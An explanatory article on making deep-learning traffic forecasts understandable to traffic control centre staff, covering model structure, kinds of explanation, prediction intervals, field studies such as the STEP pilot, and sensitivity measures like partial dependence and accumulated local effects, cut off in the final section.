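# Explaining traffic prediction models to traffic managers

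## How traffic forecasts are made and who uses them

A traffic prediction model forecasts conditions on a road network, usually speed, flow (the number of vehicles passing a point per hour), queue length or travel time, from a few minutes to an hour or two ahead. Its intended users include traffic managers, who work in a traffic control centre and decide on signs, signals, diversions and the dispatch of crews. They are not machine-learning specialists. Most current research on such forecasts uses deep learning, in which a training program adjusts a very large number of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs come close to past measurements. The resulting model is normally a black box, meaning that a person can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to give people a usable account of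 that process, or at least of how the output depends on the input.

### The traffic control centre

A traffic control centre is a staffed room where an authority monitors and manages its roads. England's motorways and main trunk roads have ten, according to *Operational technology*, the equipment strategy of National Highways, the company that runs them. Seven are regional, one is national and two look after tunnels. About 350 operators work in these centres, using some 8,750 traffic monitoring sites, 4,000 cameras, 250 weather monitoring sites and 10,500 electronic signs. The regional centres never close. According to National Highways' *Customer service and operations*, their operators watch traffic conditions, set signals for incidents, roadworks and congestion, take calls from the public, talk to the police, fire, ambulance and recovery services, and send traffic officers where they are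 needed.

Much of the data comes from inductive loops, coils of wire in the road surface that detect vehicles passing over them. Radar and video detectors do the same from the roadside, and vehicles that report their own position supply some of the data these detectors miss. The table lists the main measures available to a traffic manager. Most appear in *Highway Network Operations*, a guide from PIARC, the World Road Association.

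| Measure | How it works | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Variable message signs | Roadside displays show warnings, journey times or diversion advice | Drivers slow down, change route or change their travel time |
| Ramp metering | Signals on a slip road limit how many vehicles join at once | Smoother merging and some diversion |
| Variable speed limits | Electronic signs change the limit on a stretch of road | Steadier flow, or a safe speed near an incident |
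| Lane signals | Overhead signs open or close individual lanes | Extra capacity, or a clear lane around an obstruction |
| Signal plans | Staff or software change the green times at junctions | Better movement through linked junctions |
| Crews | Patrols, recovery vehicles and emergency services go to the scene | Faster response to an incident |

*Predictive Analytics for Traffic Management Systems* (Shah, Pecheux and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US Federal Highway Administration, distinguishes four levels of response. Static plans follow the calendar, reactive and responsive plans follow an observed change on the road, and proactive plans anticipate conditions. Only proactive management needs a forecast. After a crash, for instance, managers could use a forecast of the queue's length to decide which message signs should show a warning and where a crew should set up advance signs.

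Shah and colleagues found that most traffic management systems in the United States still did not use prediction in 2024. The few tools in use were generally separate from the main control software, so operators might have to type in the details of an incident themselves. A handful of vendors had advertised predictive features, but many later dropped the term because the predictions could not match an experienced operator. Shah and colleagues call the products they reviewed "essentially black-box offerings" because the vendors kept their data and methods secret for commercial reasons. Disclosure would remove that kind of opacity, but it would help much less with a deep learning model, which is hard to understand even when every weight is public.

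More recent systems play a larger part in daily operations. On Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee's transportation department built 67 overhead gantries and connected them to an AI-based decision support system. The system analyses conditions in real time and recommends speed limits, lane control, traveller information and signal timings to the control centre. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026) reports, as one lesson from the project, that model development should ideally wait until the detectors deliver reliable data.

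### The forecasting task

Early forecasters treated each point on the road separately, using statistical methods such as ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), which predicts the next value in a series from recent values and forecast errors. These methods tend to follow average behaviour and miss peaks and rapid swings. *Deep Learning for Road Traffic Forecasting* (Manibardo, Laña and Del Ser, 2020) gives this weakness as the main reason researchers moved to methods that learn patterns from large datasets.

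The newer models forecast a whole network at once. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, stated the task as follows. Let X(t) be a table of readings at time t, with one row for each detector and one column for each measured quantity, and let G be a description of how the road network connects the detectors. The task is to find a function h that turns the last T′ tables into the next T:

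h( X(t − T′ + 1), …, X(t); G ) ≈ X(t + 1), …, X(t + T)

With readings every five minutes and T′ = T = 12, a common choice, the model uses the past hour to forecast the next one. Models can also take other inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Learning-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2024) combines speed records from 3,169 road segments in Thousand Oaks, California, with the day of the week, the hour, temperature, wind speed, precipitation and humidity, as well as fixed facts such as speed limits and the number of lanes.

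The gain in accuracy depends on how far ahead the forecast is. On 207 loop detectors in Los Angeles, the 2017 model's 15-minute forecasts were off by 7.3% on average, compared with 9.6% for ARIMA and 13.0% for a plain historical average. At one hour the errors were 10.5%, 17.4% and 13.0%, so ARIMA was less accurate than the historical average and the deep model's advantage over that average had shrunk by more than half. Manibardo and colleagues compared techniques across several kinds of road and found that deep learning was not the best in every case.

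### Inside a typical deep model

A typical model alternates between layers that process data across time and layers that process it across the road network. Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models*, trained such a model on a year of records from 498 loop detectors on English trunk roads. The model uses the last twelve half-hour intervals to forecast flow and speed in the next one. For each detector and interval, it receives thirteen numbers: flow, speed, a marker for each showing whether the reading is missing, the time of day, seven numbers that encode the day of the week, and a marker for public holidays. One forecast for the network therefore uses 498 × 12 × 13 = 77,688 numbers, many of them repeated because the time and calendar values are the same for every detector.

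The first layer is recurrent, which means that it works through the twelve intervals in order and carries a running summary from each to the next. The summary, called the hidden state, is a list of 32 numbers for each detector. At every interval the layer computes a candidate state from the new readings and the old state, then blends old and candidate:

new state = z × old state + (1 − z) × candidate

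The layer recomputes the blending factor z, which lies between 0 and 1, at every interval and separately for each of the 32 numbers. The closer z is to 1, the more of the old value the layer keeps and the less of the candidate it mixes in. For example, if the old value is 0.8, the candidate is 0.2 and z is 0.75, the new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Engineers call this kind of layer a gated recurrent unit.

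The next layer is a graph layer, which makes the model a graph neural network. A graph is a set of points, here detectors or road segments, with links between them. Distance on the map is a poor guide to which points to link, because two detectors on opposite carriageways can stand metres apart and record quite different traffic. The 2017 Los Angeles model used distance along the road instead. It gave each pair of detectors a link of strength exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the road distance and σ the standard deviation of such distances, and no link beyond a cut-off. At d = σ the strength is 0.37, and at twice that distance it is 0.02. Some later designs learn the links from data. One is Graph WaveNet, which *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) compares with other models. Learned links can capture dependencies that are missing from the map, but they do not have to correspond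 to roads.

In the English model, two road segments count as neighbours if they meet at a junction. The graph layer multiplies the neighbours' hidden states by attention weights, numbers that the model computes to set how much each neighbour counts (whether they also explain a forecast is disputed). It adds up the results, sets negative values to zero, and mixes the total with the segment's own state:

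updated state = (1 − ρ) × own state + ρ × neighbours' combined state

When the share ρ is near 0, the neighbours have almost no effect at this step. A second recurrent layer follows, and the three layers together form an encoder, which condenses the twelve past intervals. A decoder with the same three layers then produces the forecast. During training, the software compares forecasts with what the detectors later measured and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the squared error. On 73 days held back from training, the model's average error was about 124 vehicles per hour and 1.6 miles per hour. Over the whole year, the detectors recorded a mean flow of 1,426 vehicles per hour and a mean speed of 60.6 miles per hour.

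This procedure does not give any individual weight a meaning that a traffic manager could use. *Efficient Traffic Prediction at Scale* (Lone, Abouelela and colleagues, 2026) reports 131,996 weights in the standard version of a small, widely used graph model when it covered 207 detectors, and 293,276 when it covered 627. A shorter list would be little easier to interpret. A weight in the first recurrent layer of the English model multiplies a number with no physical unit, and the weight's effect on the forecast depends on the blending factors, the neighbouring segments and every later layer. The model also uses the same weight for all 498 detectors, so that weight may raise the forecast in one place and lower it in another.

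One part of a model can also make up for the loss of another. Li, Chen and Jin retrained their English model without the graph layer in its encoder, then without the one in its decoder. The average flow error was 118.3 vehicles per hour without the encoder's layer and 117.8 without the decoder's, compared with 124.3 for the full model. With both layers removed, it rose to 127.8. They trained each version only once, so the small differences mean little, but neither layer was needed as long as the other remained. Lone and colleagues, who repeated their training five times, similarly found that removing one of the two main blocks in a different design raised the average error by at most 1.8%. A large weight may therefore belong to a component that the forecast doesn't need.

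### An invented example

A model small enough to work out by hand makes it easier to see what an explanation has to convey. The following one is an invention and describes no real road. It forecasts the speed f, in km/h, on a stretch of motorway some minutes ahead:

f = s − 0.02 × max(0, u − 3000) × (1 + r)

Here s is the current speed in km/h, u is the upstream flow in vehicles per hour, and r is 1 in rain and 0 when the road is dry. The term max(0, u − 3000) is the amount by which the upstream flow exceeds 3,000 vehicles per hour, or zero if it doesn't.

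| Case | s | u | r | Calculation | Forecast f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100 | 3000 | 0 | 100 − 0.02 × 0 × 1 | 100 km/h |
| Today | 90 | 4000 | 1 | 90 − 0.02 × 1000 × 2 | 50 km/h |

Upstream flow makes no difference until it passes 3,000. Beyond that point, every further 100 vehicles per hour take 2 km/h off the forecast on a dry road and 4 km/h in rain. Rain has no effect of its own: at or below 3,000 vehicles per hour the forecast is the same wet or dry. The question "how much does rain matter?" therefore has no single answer even in a model with three inputs. (The formula is only good for cases near these two, since a heavy enough flow would push the forecast below zero.)

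Real models have thousands of inputs, including readings from both upstream and downstream, and no such readable formula. The full equation for even the smallest network that Lone and colleagues tested would contain more than a hundred thousand weights.

### Types of explanation

A local explanation accounts for a single forecast, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across many. In the invented example, "today's forecast is low because upstream flow is 1,000 above the threshold and it is raining" is a local explanation, and "flow above 3,000 lowers the forecast, twice as steeply in rain" is a global one. The local explanation is more useful to a traffic manager deciding whether to lower a speed limit in the next five minutes, and the global one is more useful to someone judging whether the centre should adopt the model.

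Explanations also differ in where they come from. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes models that people can interpret directly from post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. For example, someone who could run the invented model but not see its formula might change r from 1 to 0, see today's forecast rise from 50 to 70 km/h, and give the post hoc explanation that rain had lowered it by 20 km/h. A self-explaining model's structure or output is supposed to show how it produced the forecast, as the printed formula does here. The label covers different kinds of model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes simple models that are readable without additions from complex ones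 whose designers have added components to make them explainable.

A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. One common technique fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the black box's behaviour around one forecast. Wang and colleagues point out that this simplification loses some fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. For the invented model, a surrogate fitted near today's case might be the rule "every extra 100 vehicles per hour upstream lowers speed by 4 km/h". This rule is exactly right this afternoon, while the road is wet, but it overstates the effect by a factor of two on a dry road, and there is no effect below 3,000 vehicles per hour.

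The fidelity of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the forecast. Phillips and colleagues call the two explanation accuracy and decision accuracy. Suppose a model forecasts 50 km/h because of heavy upstream flow and rain, but traffic runs at 80. The forecast is badly wrong, but an explanation that cites the flow and rain is still faithful. Sometimes a forecast is right but its explanation describes a calculation that the model never made.

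## What traffic managers need from a forecast

An explanation has to suit its reader as well as the model. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define a model as explainable to a given audience if the details or reasons it provides make its working clear or easy for that audience to understand. They based this on a dictionary definition of "explanation" and added the audience because the right choice of details and the clarity of the result both depend on the reader.

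Under this definition, a model can be clear to one group and opaque to another. Linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, is one of the most transparent techniques in the field. Even so, non-experts may need a chart or another post hoc explanation to understand it, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. Similarly, an engineer can read the invented speed formula directly, but a colleague who doesn't work with formulas may need it put into words.

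Audiences also want explanations for different purposes. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) describes Biecek and Samek's distinction between explanations that help researchers and developers understand and improve a model, and those that address end users' concerns about trust in predictions, responsibility, law and ethics. Traffic managers are end users, but on shift they need something narrower, a reason to act on a particular forecast or to doubt it. A developer would want to know that a model relies too heavily on whether it is Friday. A traffic manager cannot fix that during a shift, but can check a camera if the explanation points to an unusual reading at a particular junction.

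### Requirements for a usable model

*From Data to Actions in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Laña, Sanchez-Medina and colleagues, 2020) describes what a data-based transport model needs before people can act on its output, a quality the paper calls actionability. The requirements fall under five headings: a model should be usable, keep working as traffic and equipment change, take account of traffic theory, fit the rules and resources of the place where it runs, and transfer to other locations or datasets. Not every application needs all five, and a model can meet each of them to varying degrees.

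Understanding is part of usability. Laña and colleagues want people who are not AI specialists to see how information passes through the model, especially how strongly the output depends on each input. They argue that staff who understand this can trust the model to the right extent and work out how to use it in their decisions. Users should also know where a slight change in the inputs would lead to a completely different decision.

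Suppose a control centre uses the invented model to warn drivers whenever the forecast speed falls below 60 km/h. When the current speed is 90 km/h and it is raining, the model forecasts 60.4 km/h at an upstream flow of 3,740 vehicles per hour and 59.6 km/h at 3,760. A difference of 20 vehicles per hour therefore determines whether the centre warns drivers. A traffic manager who knows the forecast is this close to the threshold can check a camera before relying on it.

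These requirements come from a review of research, not from interviews or trials. Laña and colleagues found no established scale for measuring how well decision makers can use a model's output. They also observed that in most studies, researchers report good accuracy but don't test what anyone could do with the forecasts.

### Explanation, accuracy, confidence and what-if answers

People who ask for a forecast they can rely on may want several things, only one of which is an explanation. The table uses today's case from the invented example, where the forecast is 50 km/h. The accuracy and confidence figures are also invented.

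| Request | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How good have the forecasts been? | On average they missed the measured speed by 6 km/h |
| Confidence | How far off might this one be? | The speed has a 90% chance of lying between 38 and 62 km/h |
| What-if answer | What would the forecast be if something changed? | 70 km/h if a diversion took 500 vehicles per hour off the upstream flow |
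| Explanation | Why is the forecast 50 km/h? | Upstream flow is 1,000 above the threshold, and rain doubles its effect |

A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A black box may have an excellent record without offering any reasons, and a simple formula may be easy to follow but often wrong. What-if answers and explanations overlap, because both can come from changing an input and running the model again. They differ in purpose. A traffic manager can divert vehicles but can't stop the rain, so a forecast for dry weather helps to explain today's figure without offering an option. (A changed forecast also need not match what would happen on the road.)

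### Confidence in a single forecast

An average error hides differences between individual forecasts. Laña and colleagues give the example of a model that scores well overall but is less reliable in peak hours than at night. Washington State's transport department has a system that forecasts truck parking up to six hours ahead at 13 sites. Its accuracy is about 88%, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025), a report from the US National Operations Center of Excellence. Managers can't tell from that figure alone whether tonight's forecast for one site is more or less reliable than usual.

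A prediction interval gives this information. It is a range that should contain the later measurement with a stated probability. Traffic researchers often call it a confidence interval, although in statistics that term strictly means a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as a long-run average. If y is the speed that the detectors go on to measure, and L and U are the ends of a 90% interval, then:

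P(L ≤ y ≤ U) = 0.9

A simple way to set L and U is to collect the model's errors on data held back from training and find the margin that covers 90% of them. The errors have to come from conditions similar to those being forecast. Suppose a centre has 1,000 past forecasts, 200 of them from peak hours. A margin of 6 km/h either way covers 780 of the 800 off-peak measurements and 120 of the 200 peak ones. That is 900 out of 1,000, so the 90% label is correct overall, but the interval contains the measured speed only 60% of the time in peak hours. Separate margins for peak and off-peak hours would fix this. Incidents are harder, because a centre may have few past cases that resemble the present one.

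Other methods compare the forecasts of several models. Laña and colleagues cite work that used a committee of models to produce the interval. Wide differences between the models' forecasts are a useful warning, but close agreement is weaker evidence that the forecast is reliable, because models trained on the same records can make the same mistake.

An interval can change a decision even when the explanation stays the same. For example, a centre might warn drivers when traffic falls below 60 km/h, and the model might forecast 50 km/h because of heavy upstream flow in the rain. An interval from 45 to 55 is a good reason to switch on the sign. With an interval from 30 to 75, there is a real chance that the warning would be unnecessary.

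Few researchers publish such intervals with their traffic models, partly because the method for calculating them usually has to suit the model. Little is also known about how transport staff would use them. In a thesis based partly on interviews at Québec's transport ministry, Sharbatdar (2020) found a lack of research on how transport decision makers handle uncertain data and read charts of uncertainty.

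### The STEP survey and pilot

The most direct evidence from control centres is more than a decade old. It comes from STEP (Short Term Prediction), a European project that ran from 2011 to 2013 with funding from six national road administrations. Its researchers first asked control centres what they wanted from prediction, then installed a tool in one.

For *User Requirements*, Finer, Tampere and Frederix (2012) surveyed control centres in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Belgium between January and March 2012 and received 15 responses. About 80% were optimistic that short-term prediction could help with congestion, though only four of the centres had any experience with such tools. Staff attitudes were generally cooler, with 60% neither positive nor negative. The researchers wondered whether the optimism was based on realistic expectations.

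The survey listed five factors that might influence a decision to use prediction. All 14 respondents who rated accuracy agreed that it mattered, eight of them strongly. Eleven, or about three quarters of the whole group, wanted evidence of successful use in other centres and in live trials. Eleven named cost, five named acceptance by their own staff, and only two named European standards. Comprehensibility was not on the list, so the survey didn't measure how much the centres would have valued an explanation.

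Respondents were clearly interested in what-if answers. Over half considered predictors that could generate scenarios the most useful. Twelve of the 15 rated a tool that compares several management responses as very useful or essential, while eight said the same of a tool that forecasts only what will happen if nobody intervenes. British control centre representatives, consulted separately, debated whether operators' experience already did the same job as what-if tools. When an incident develops, operators generally start from a response that worked before and adjust it if necessary.

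Respondents generally wanted forecasts of travel time and speed for 30 to 90 minutes ahead, with an accuracy of around 80%. Most didn't explain whether 80% meant a maximum error of 20% or the share of forecasts that turned out right, which are very different targets. They preferred a map display with colour-coded roads and alerts for abnormal conditions.

The live trial took place in Utrecht, where the Dutch national control centre and a regional one share a building. Staff there had access to a predictor for five months. *STEP Project Evaluation Report* (Finer, Van Vuren and colleagues, 2013) describes how the developers adapted the display to the staff's requests. Two maps side by side showed current and predicted traffic, and an animation ran through the past 40 minutes and the next 20. A graph compared the total length of queues with the average for that time of day. The traffic managers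 liked the interface but had stopped using the tool by the end of the pilot.

At its core was a physical model of traffic, not a black box. The Lighthill-Whitham-Richards model, which dates from the 1950s, treats vehicles on a road as a fluid. In its basic form, it combines a rule that vehicles neither appear nor vanish between junctions with an assumption that flow depends only on density:

∂k/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0, with q = Q(k)

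Here k is the density in vehicles per kilometre, q the flow in vehicles per hour, x the position along the road and t the time. The curve Q gives the flow at each density, and its highest point is the road's capacity.

A queue forecast can be easy to follow, even without the equation, and still be wrong because it assumes the wrong capacity. If 4,000 vehicles per hour arrive at a bottleneck that can pass only 3,600, the queue grows by 400 vehicles per hour, or 100 in 15 minutes. If the true capacity is 3,200, the queue grows by 200 vehicles in that time, so a forecast that assumed 3,600 would miss half of the growth.

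The weak point of the Utrecht forecasts was estimating road capacity. The software tracked each queue and adjusted the capacities in the model until it reproduced the detector measurements. This worked well for one queue behind one bottleneck. But around Utrecht, queues regularly spill back over junctions, bottlenecks affect one another and jams move along the road, and the software couldn't handle these patterns. Staff judged only the first 15 minutes of the forecasts good enough, whereas Finer and colleagues concluded that a useful tool needs reasonable accuracy for at least 20 minutes.

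Poor forecasts were the main reason the traffic managers gave up on the tool, but there were others. A new system of live camera images arrived during the pilot and took up space on each person's nine screens, so the predictor was sometimes hidden behind other windows. The predictor was also offline while the developers prepared a new version. Even so, the centre's managers thought staff would very likely still have been using it if the forecasts had been good enough.

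The pilot was not a controlled test of explanations. It had no comparison group, the display showed where queues would form but not how the model had calculated them, and one of the four evaluators worked for Fileradar, the company that had developed the predictor. Still, an understandable mechanism and a popular interface did not make up for weak forecasts, and explaining a black-box model with equally weak forecasts would not make up for them either.

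The evaluators recommended showing forecasts on their own at first, and adding advice about what to do only once staff trusted the forecasts. Control centre staff had also asked for regular reports on how accurate the tool had been. Both suggestions imply that trust develops with experience. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study based on observations and interviews with practising and trainee air traffic controllers, similarly describes trust as something people achieve and maintain in their daily work. An explanation may help staff with an individual forecast, but it can't replace a record of accurate forecasts.

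### Doubts about the data

Some requests for transparency concern the data, not the model. Sharbatdar, Lamine and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of Transports Québec, the provincial transport agency, in December 2018 for *Capturing the Practices, Challenges, and Needs of Transportation Decision-Makers* (2020). Six worked on transport models, and the rest worked in fields such as sustainable transport, road surfaces, road design and major construction projects. None was a control-room operator, so their needs are only a partial guide to those of traffic managers. People who plan road closures, for example, need recent, fine-scale data but seldom have to decide within minutes.

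One modeller complained that traffic data from private companies such as Google was a "big black box" whose quality the agency couldn't check. Another employee described seeing vehicle counts fall without knowing whether the weather, an accident or the season was the cause. The interviewees wanted to know how the data had been collected, how large the samples were and how accurate the estimates were. They also wanted displays that were quick to produce and easy to read. Depending on their job, some wanted the raw data to calculate their own indicators, while others, including project managers who needed to pass on information quickly, preferred ready-made figures and graphs.

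An explanation that traces a forecast to its inputs doesn't show whether those inputs are correct. Suppose a model forecasts a queue because one detector records a sudden drop in speed. An explanation that names the detector is faithful to the model even if the detector is faulty. A traffic manager also needs to know whether the reading is current and whether nearby detectors show a similar drop. Without that information, a clear explanation can make a forecast based on a bad reading seem justified.

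More recent surveys also rank data high among concerns. In a survey by the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), 77.3% of respondents called traffic management and optimisation a critical area for AI. The most common worry was data quality and availability, at 76%, followed by security at 69.3% and reliability at 61.3%, according to AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Survey Reviews Impact of AI on Operations*. AASHTO counts 76 responses from 51 state-level transport departments. But these figures concern AI in general, so a respondent worried about reliability may not have been thinking of traffic forecasts.

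### Attention and expertise in the control centre

Operators also have to fit reading an explanation around their other work. *Transportation Operations Center Operator Retention and Workload Mitigation Strategies* (Goodall, 2025) reports on visits to all five of Virginia's road operations centres between September 2023 and March 2024. The operators watched cameras, dispatch messages, sensors and crowdsourced data while listening to the radio and dealing with police and safety patrols. They made little use of reports from the Waze navigation app because the data were poor.

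Virginia planned to investigate software that would combine incoming information on one screen, but dropped the idea after the first observations showed that nearly all incoming text already arrived in a single alert feed. Interviews with staff in other states suggested that scattered data were a bigger problem there. The best place for an explanation therefore depends on the centre. Where an alert feed already works, a short reason next to the alert is probably more useful than another window, especially given what happened to the predictor in Utrecht.

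Few of the people who would read such explanations have training in AI. On 24 June 2025, NOCoE brought together 43 practitioners from 28 agencies for an online exchange about AI in road operations. Of the 29 who answered a question about their knowledge of AI, 22 were just starting to learn or had worked with it only marginally. Fifteen of 20 said their organisation offered no AI training. The participants had chosen to attend a meeting on AI, so the average traffic manager may well know less.

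Traffic managers without AI training can still be experts in traffic. At the same meeting, Kyle Nelson of Michigan's transport department argued that specialists in the relevant field should review what AI systems produce, rather than staff glancing at it and approving it. Nelson was speaking mainly about generative AI, but the point also applies to forecasts. A traffic manager may not know what a hidden state is, but can often tell whether a queue at a certain junction normally affects the next one. The manager can use that knowledge if an explanation names the junction, but not if it only states that the model used current conditions.

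Neither the Virginia visits nor the polls at the exchange tested which kinds of explanation traffic managers would find useful. A proposal to study how operators and AI systems work together in US traffic management centres appeared in June 2025, but NOCoE's *Human-AI Collaboration in TMC Operations* (2025) lists it as not funded. Surveys could show which explanations managers prefer, but measuring whether explanations lead to better decisions requires a trial.

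### Tests for an explanation

The requirements and the experience of control centres suggest four tests for an explanation for traffic managers. These tests are worth applying only when the forecasts are accurate enough to use.

- The explanation should be relevant to the decision. It should name something that the traffic manager can act on or check, such as unusually heavy flow at a particular junction. A high score for "weekday input 4" would fail.
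- It should be readable in the time available. STEP's evaluators wanted predictions to reach users within about two to five minutes, and an explanation that takes as long again to read would use up much of a 20-minute forecast's value. A fair check is to let traffic managers glance at it during ordinary work and then ask them what drove the forecast.
- It should be true to the model. In the invented example, an explanation that put the effect of today's rain at 5 km/h instead of 20 would fail, however plausible it sounded.
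- It should be clear about uncertainty. The traffic manager should see a range that holds for the present conditions, not just for the average day, along with a warning if any of the readings behind the explanation are missing or doubtful.

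## How much a forecast changes when its inputs change

The sensitivity of a forecast to an input is how much the forecast changes when that input changes by a given amount. Anyone who can run the model can measure this by altering a reading and running the model again, even without knowing how it works inside. Because the test uses the model itself rather than a simplified copy, the result is exact for that change. It may not hold for larger changes, other conditions or several inputs changing at once, and researchers have developed further measures for those cases.

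| Measure | Question it helps a traffic manager with |
|---|---|
| Finite difference | What would the forecast be with 100 more vehicles per hour? |
| Partial derivative | Which readings is this forecast most sensitive to right now? |
| Elasticity | By what percentage does the forecast change if flow rises by 1%? |
| Partial dependence | How does the forecast respond to flow, averaged over all conditions on record? |
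| Accumulated local effects | How does it respond to flow in the conditions that normally accompany that flow? |
| Sobol indices | Which inputs account for most of the differences between forecasts? |

### Sensitivity of a single forecast

A finite difference is the new forecast minus the old one after a change of size h in one input:

Δf = f(u + h, other inputs) − f(u, other inputs)

In the invented example, today's forecast is 50 km/h, based on a speed of 90 km/h, an upstream flow of 4,000 vehicles per hour, and rain. Adding 100 vehicles per hour to the flow lowers the forecast to 46 km/h. On a dry road, the same increase would lower the forecast by 2 km/h, and below the threshold of 3,000 vehicles per hour it would have no effect. The size of the increase also matters. In rain, an increase from 2,950 to 3,050 vehicles per hour lowers the forecast by 2 km/h, because only half of the increase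 is above the threshold.

A partial derivative avoids the choice of step. It is the finite difference divided by h, as h shrinks towards zero:

∂f/∂u = −0.02 × (1 + r) above 3,000 vehicles per hour, and 0 below

Today the derivative is −0.04 km/h for each extra vehicle per hour. Deep learning software can calculate derivatives quickly because training uses them to adjust each weight. A single backward pass through the network gives the derivative of one forecast with respect to every input. Changing the inputs one at a time would take 77,688 extra runs for the English model described earlier, one for each input.

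However, a derivative describes the model's behavior only near the present case. *Sensitivity Analysis of Lift and Drag Coefficients for Flow over Elliptical Cylinders* (2020), which applies neural networks to fluid flow, makes this point about nonlinear problems in general. A traffic manager who used today's derivative to estimate the effect of removing 2,000 vehicles per hour would expect speed to rise by 80 km/h, to 130 km/h. The model would forecast only 90 km/h, because flow below the threshold doesn't affect its forecast.

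Derivatives with different units are also hard to compare. Today's forecast changes by 1 km/h for each km/h of current speed and by −0.04 km/h for each vehicle per hour, but this doesn't make speed 25 times as important. Elasticity removes the units by using percentages:

E = (∂f/∂u) × (u / f)

Today's elasticity for upstream flow is −0.04 × 4,000 / 50 = −3.2, so a 1% rise in flow lowers the forecast by about 3.2%. The elasticity for current speed is 1 × 90 / 50 = 1.8. On a dry road with the same speed and flow, the elasticity for flow would be about −1.1.

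Elasticity is a poor choice for some inputs. A 1% increase is meaningless for a marker that is either 0 or 1, such as rain, and the elasticity for temperature depends on whether it is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A 1% change may also be routine for one input and rare for another. Multiplying each derivative by the amount its input normally varies is often more useful. If flow typically changes by 300 vehicles per hour between readings and speed by 5 km/h, the effects on today's forecast are 12 km/h and 5 km/h respectively, so a traffic manager has good reason to watch the flow reading more closely.

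### Partial dependence

A partial dependence curve shows the average forecast at each value of one input. To draw it, an analyst takes n past records, sets the flow in all of them to the same value v, runs the model on each and averages the results. The analyst then repeats this for other values of v:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other inputs in record i), summed over all n records

Suppose the current speed is 90 km/h in every record and it rains in half of them. At a flow of 4,000 vehicles per hour, the model forecasts 70 km/h for the dry records and 50 for the wet ones, so the curve passes through their average, 60, which is wrong for both. The slope is misleading too, since it shows the forecast falling by 3 km/h for every additional 100 vehicles per hour, when it actually falls by either 2 or 4, depending on the weather.

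An analyst can draw separate curves for wet and dry conditions, or one for each record, instead of a single averaged curve. A control centre could then display the curve that matches the present weather. The averaged curve is better suited to planning, which is concerned with typical behaviour. Pourhassan and Somenahalli (2025), for instance, used partial dependence to interpret models of how travel demand between parts of Adelaide is distributed over time.

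### Traffic states that never occur

All the measures so far change one input and hold the rest fixed, but real traffic readings move together. A lane that carries 1,800 vehicles per hour at 90 km/h has a density of 20 vehicles per kilometre (flow divided by speed). If an analyst lowers the speed to 10 km/h and leaves the flow unchanged, the density becomes 180 vehicles per kilometre, or one vehicle every 5.6 metres. Cars would be about a metre apart and still be passing at the rate of a busy motorway lane.

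The same problem arises between detectors. If one detector shows 20 km/h for an hour while its close neighbours on both sides show a steady 100 km/h, the most likely cause is a broken detector. A deep model still produces a forecast from these inputs, but it saw few or no similar cases in training, so its errors on them have not been corrected. The sensitivity measured this way accurately describes how the model responds to such inputs, but it is no guide to how the model handles real traffic.

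Partial dependence is especially prone to relying on combinations of inputs that are absent from the data. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates the problem with 200 invented records in which two inputs are nearly equal. To calculate the curve where the first input is 0.3, the method averages over every recorded value of the second, even though the second is close to 0.3 whenever the first is. Most of the average therefore comes from combinations that never appear in the records. Correlated inputs are normal in traffic forecasting. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Traffic Congestion Prediction* (2026) reports correlated weather variables and dependence over time in its dataset.

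An alternative is to average the forecasts only over records in which the flow was close to v. This avoids impossible combinations of inputs but mixes their effects together. Suppose that on dry days the current speed averages 90 km/h when flow is near 3,500 and 80 km/h when it is near 4,000. The invented model's average forecasts are then 80 and 60 km/h. The curve falls by 4 km/h per 100 vehicles, twice the true effect of flow on a dry road, because half of the fall comes from the lower current speed.

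Accumulated local effects, which Apley proposed as a solution, average small changes instead of whole forecasts. The analyst divides the range of flows into intervals with boundaries z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. For each record in interval k, the analyst runs the model twice, once with the flow at each end of the interval and the other inputs as recorded, and takes the difference. Averaging these differences within each interval and adding the averages up gives the curve:

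ALE(v) = Σ (average of f(zₖ, other inputs) − f(zₖ₋₁, other inputs) over the records in interval k) − c

The sum covers all intervals up to v. The constant c makes the curve's average zero, so the curve shows changes in the forecasts, not the forecasts themselves. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a study of rule-based prediction, used 20 intervals, with boundaries chosen so that each held a similar number of records. With 10,000 records, the method takes 20,000 runs regardless of the number of intervals, whereas a partial dependence curve with 20 points takes 200,000.

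Partial dependence and accumulated local effects give different results when some combinations of inputs are missing from the records. Suppose it rains in half of all records but never when flow exceeds 4,500 vehicles per hour. Above that flow, partial dependence still treats half of the cases as rainy and shows a speed loss of 3 km/h per 100 vehicles. Accumulated local effects use only the dry records and show the correct loss of 2 km/h. Where wet and dry records are equally common, however, accumulated local effects also show 3 km/h, because they average the two conditions.

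They also still change one reading at a time, if only slightly. This shows what a single detector contributes to the forecast, but a traffic manager is more likely to ask what happens if traffic gets heavier on the whole approach. That calls for a joint change, in which the analyst alters several inputs together:

Δf = f(all inputs after the change) − f(all inputs before)

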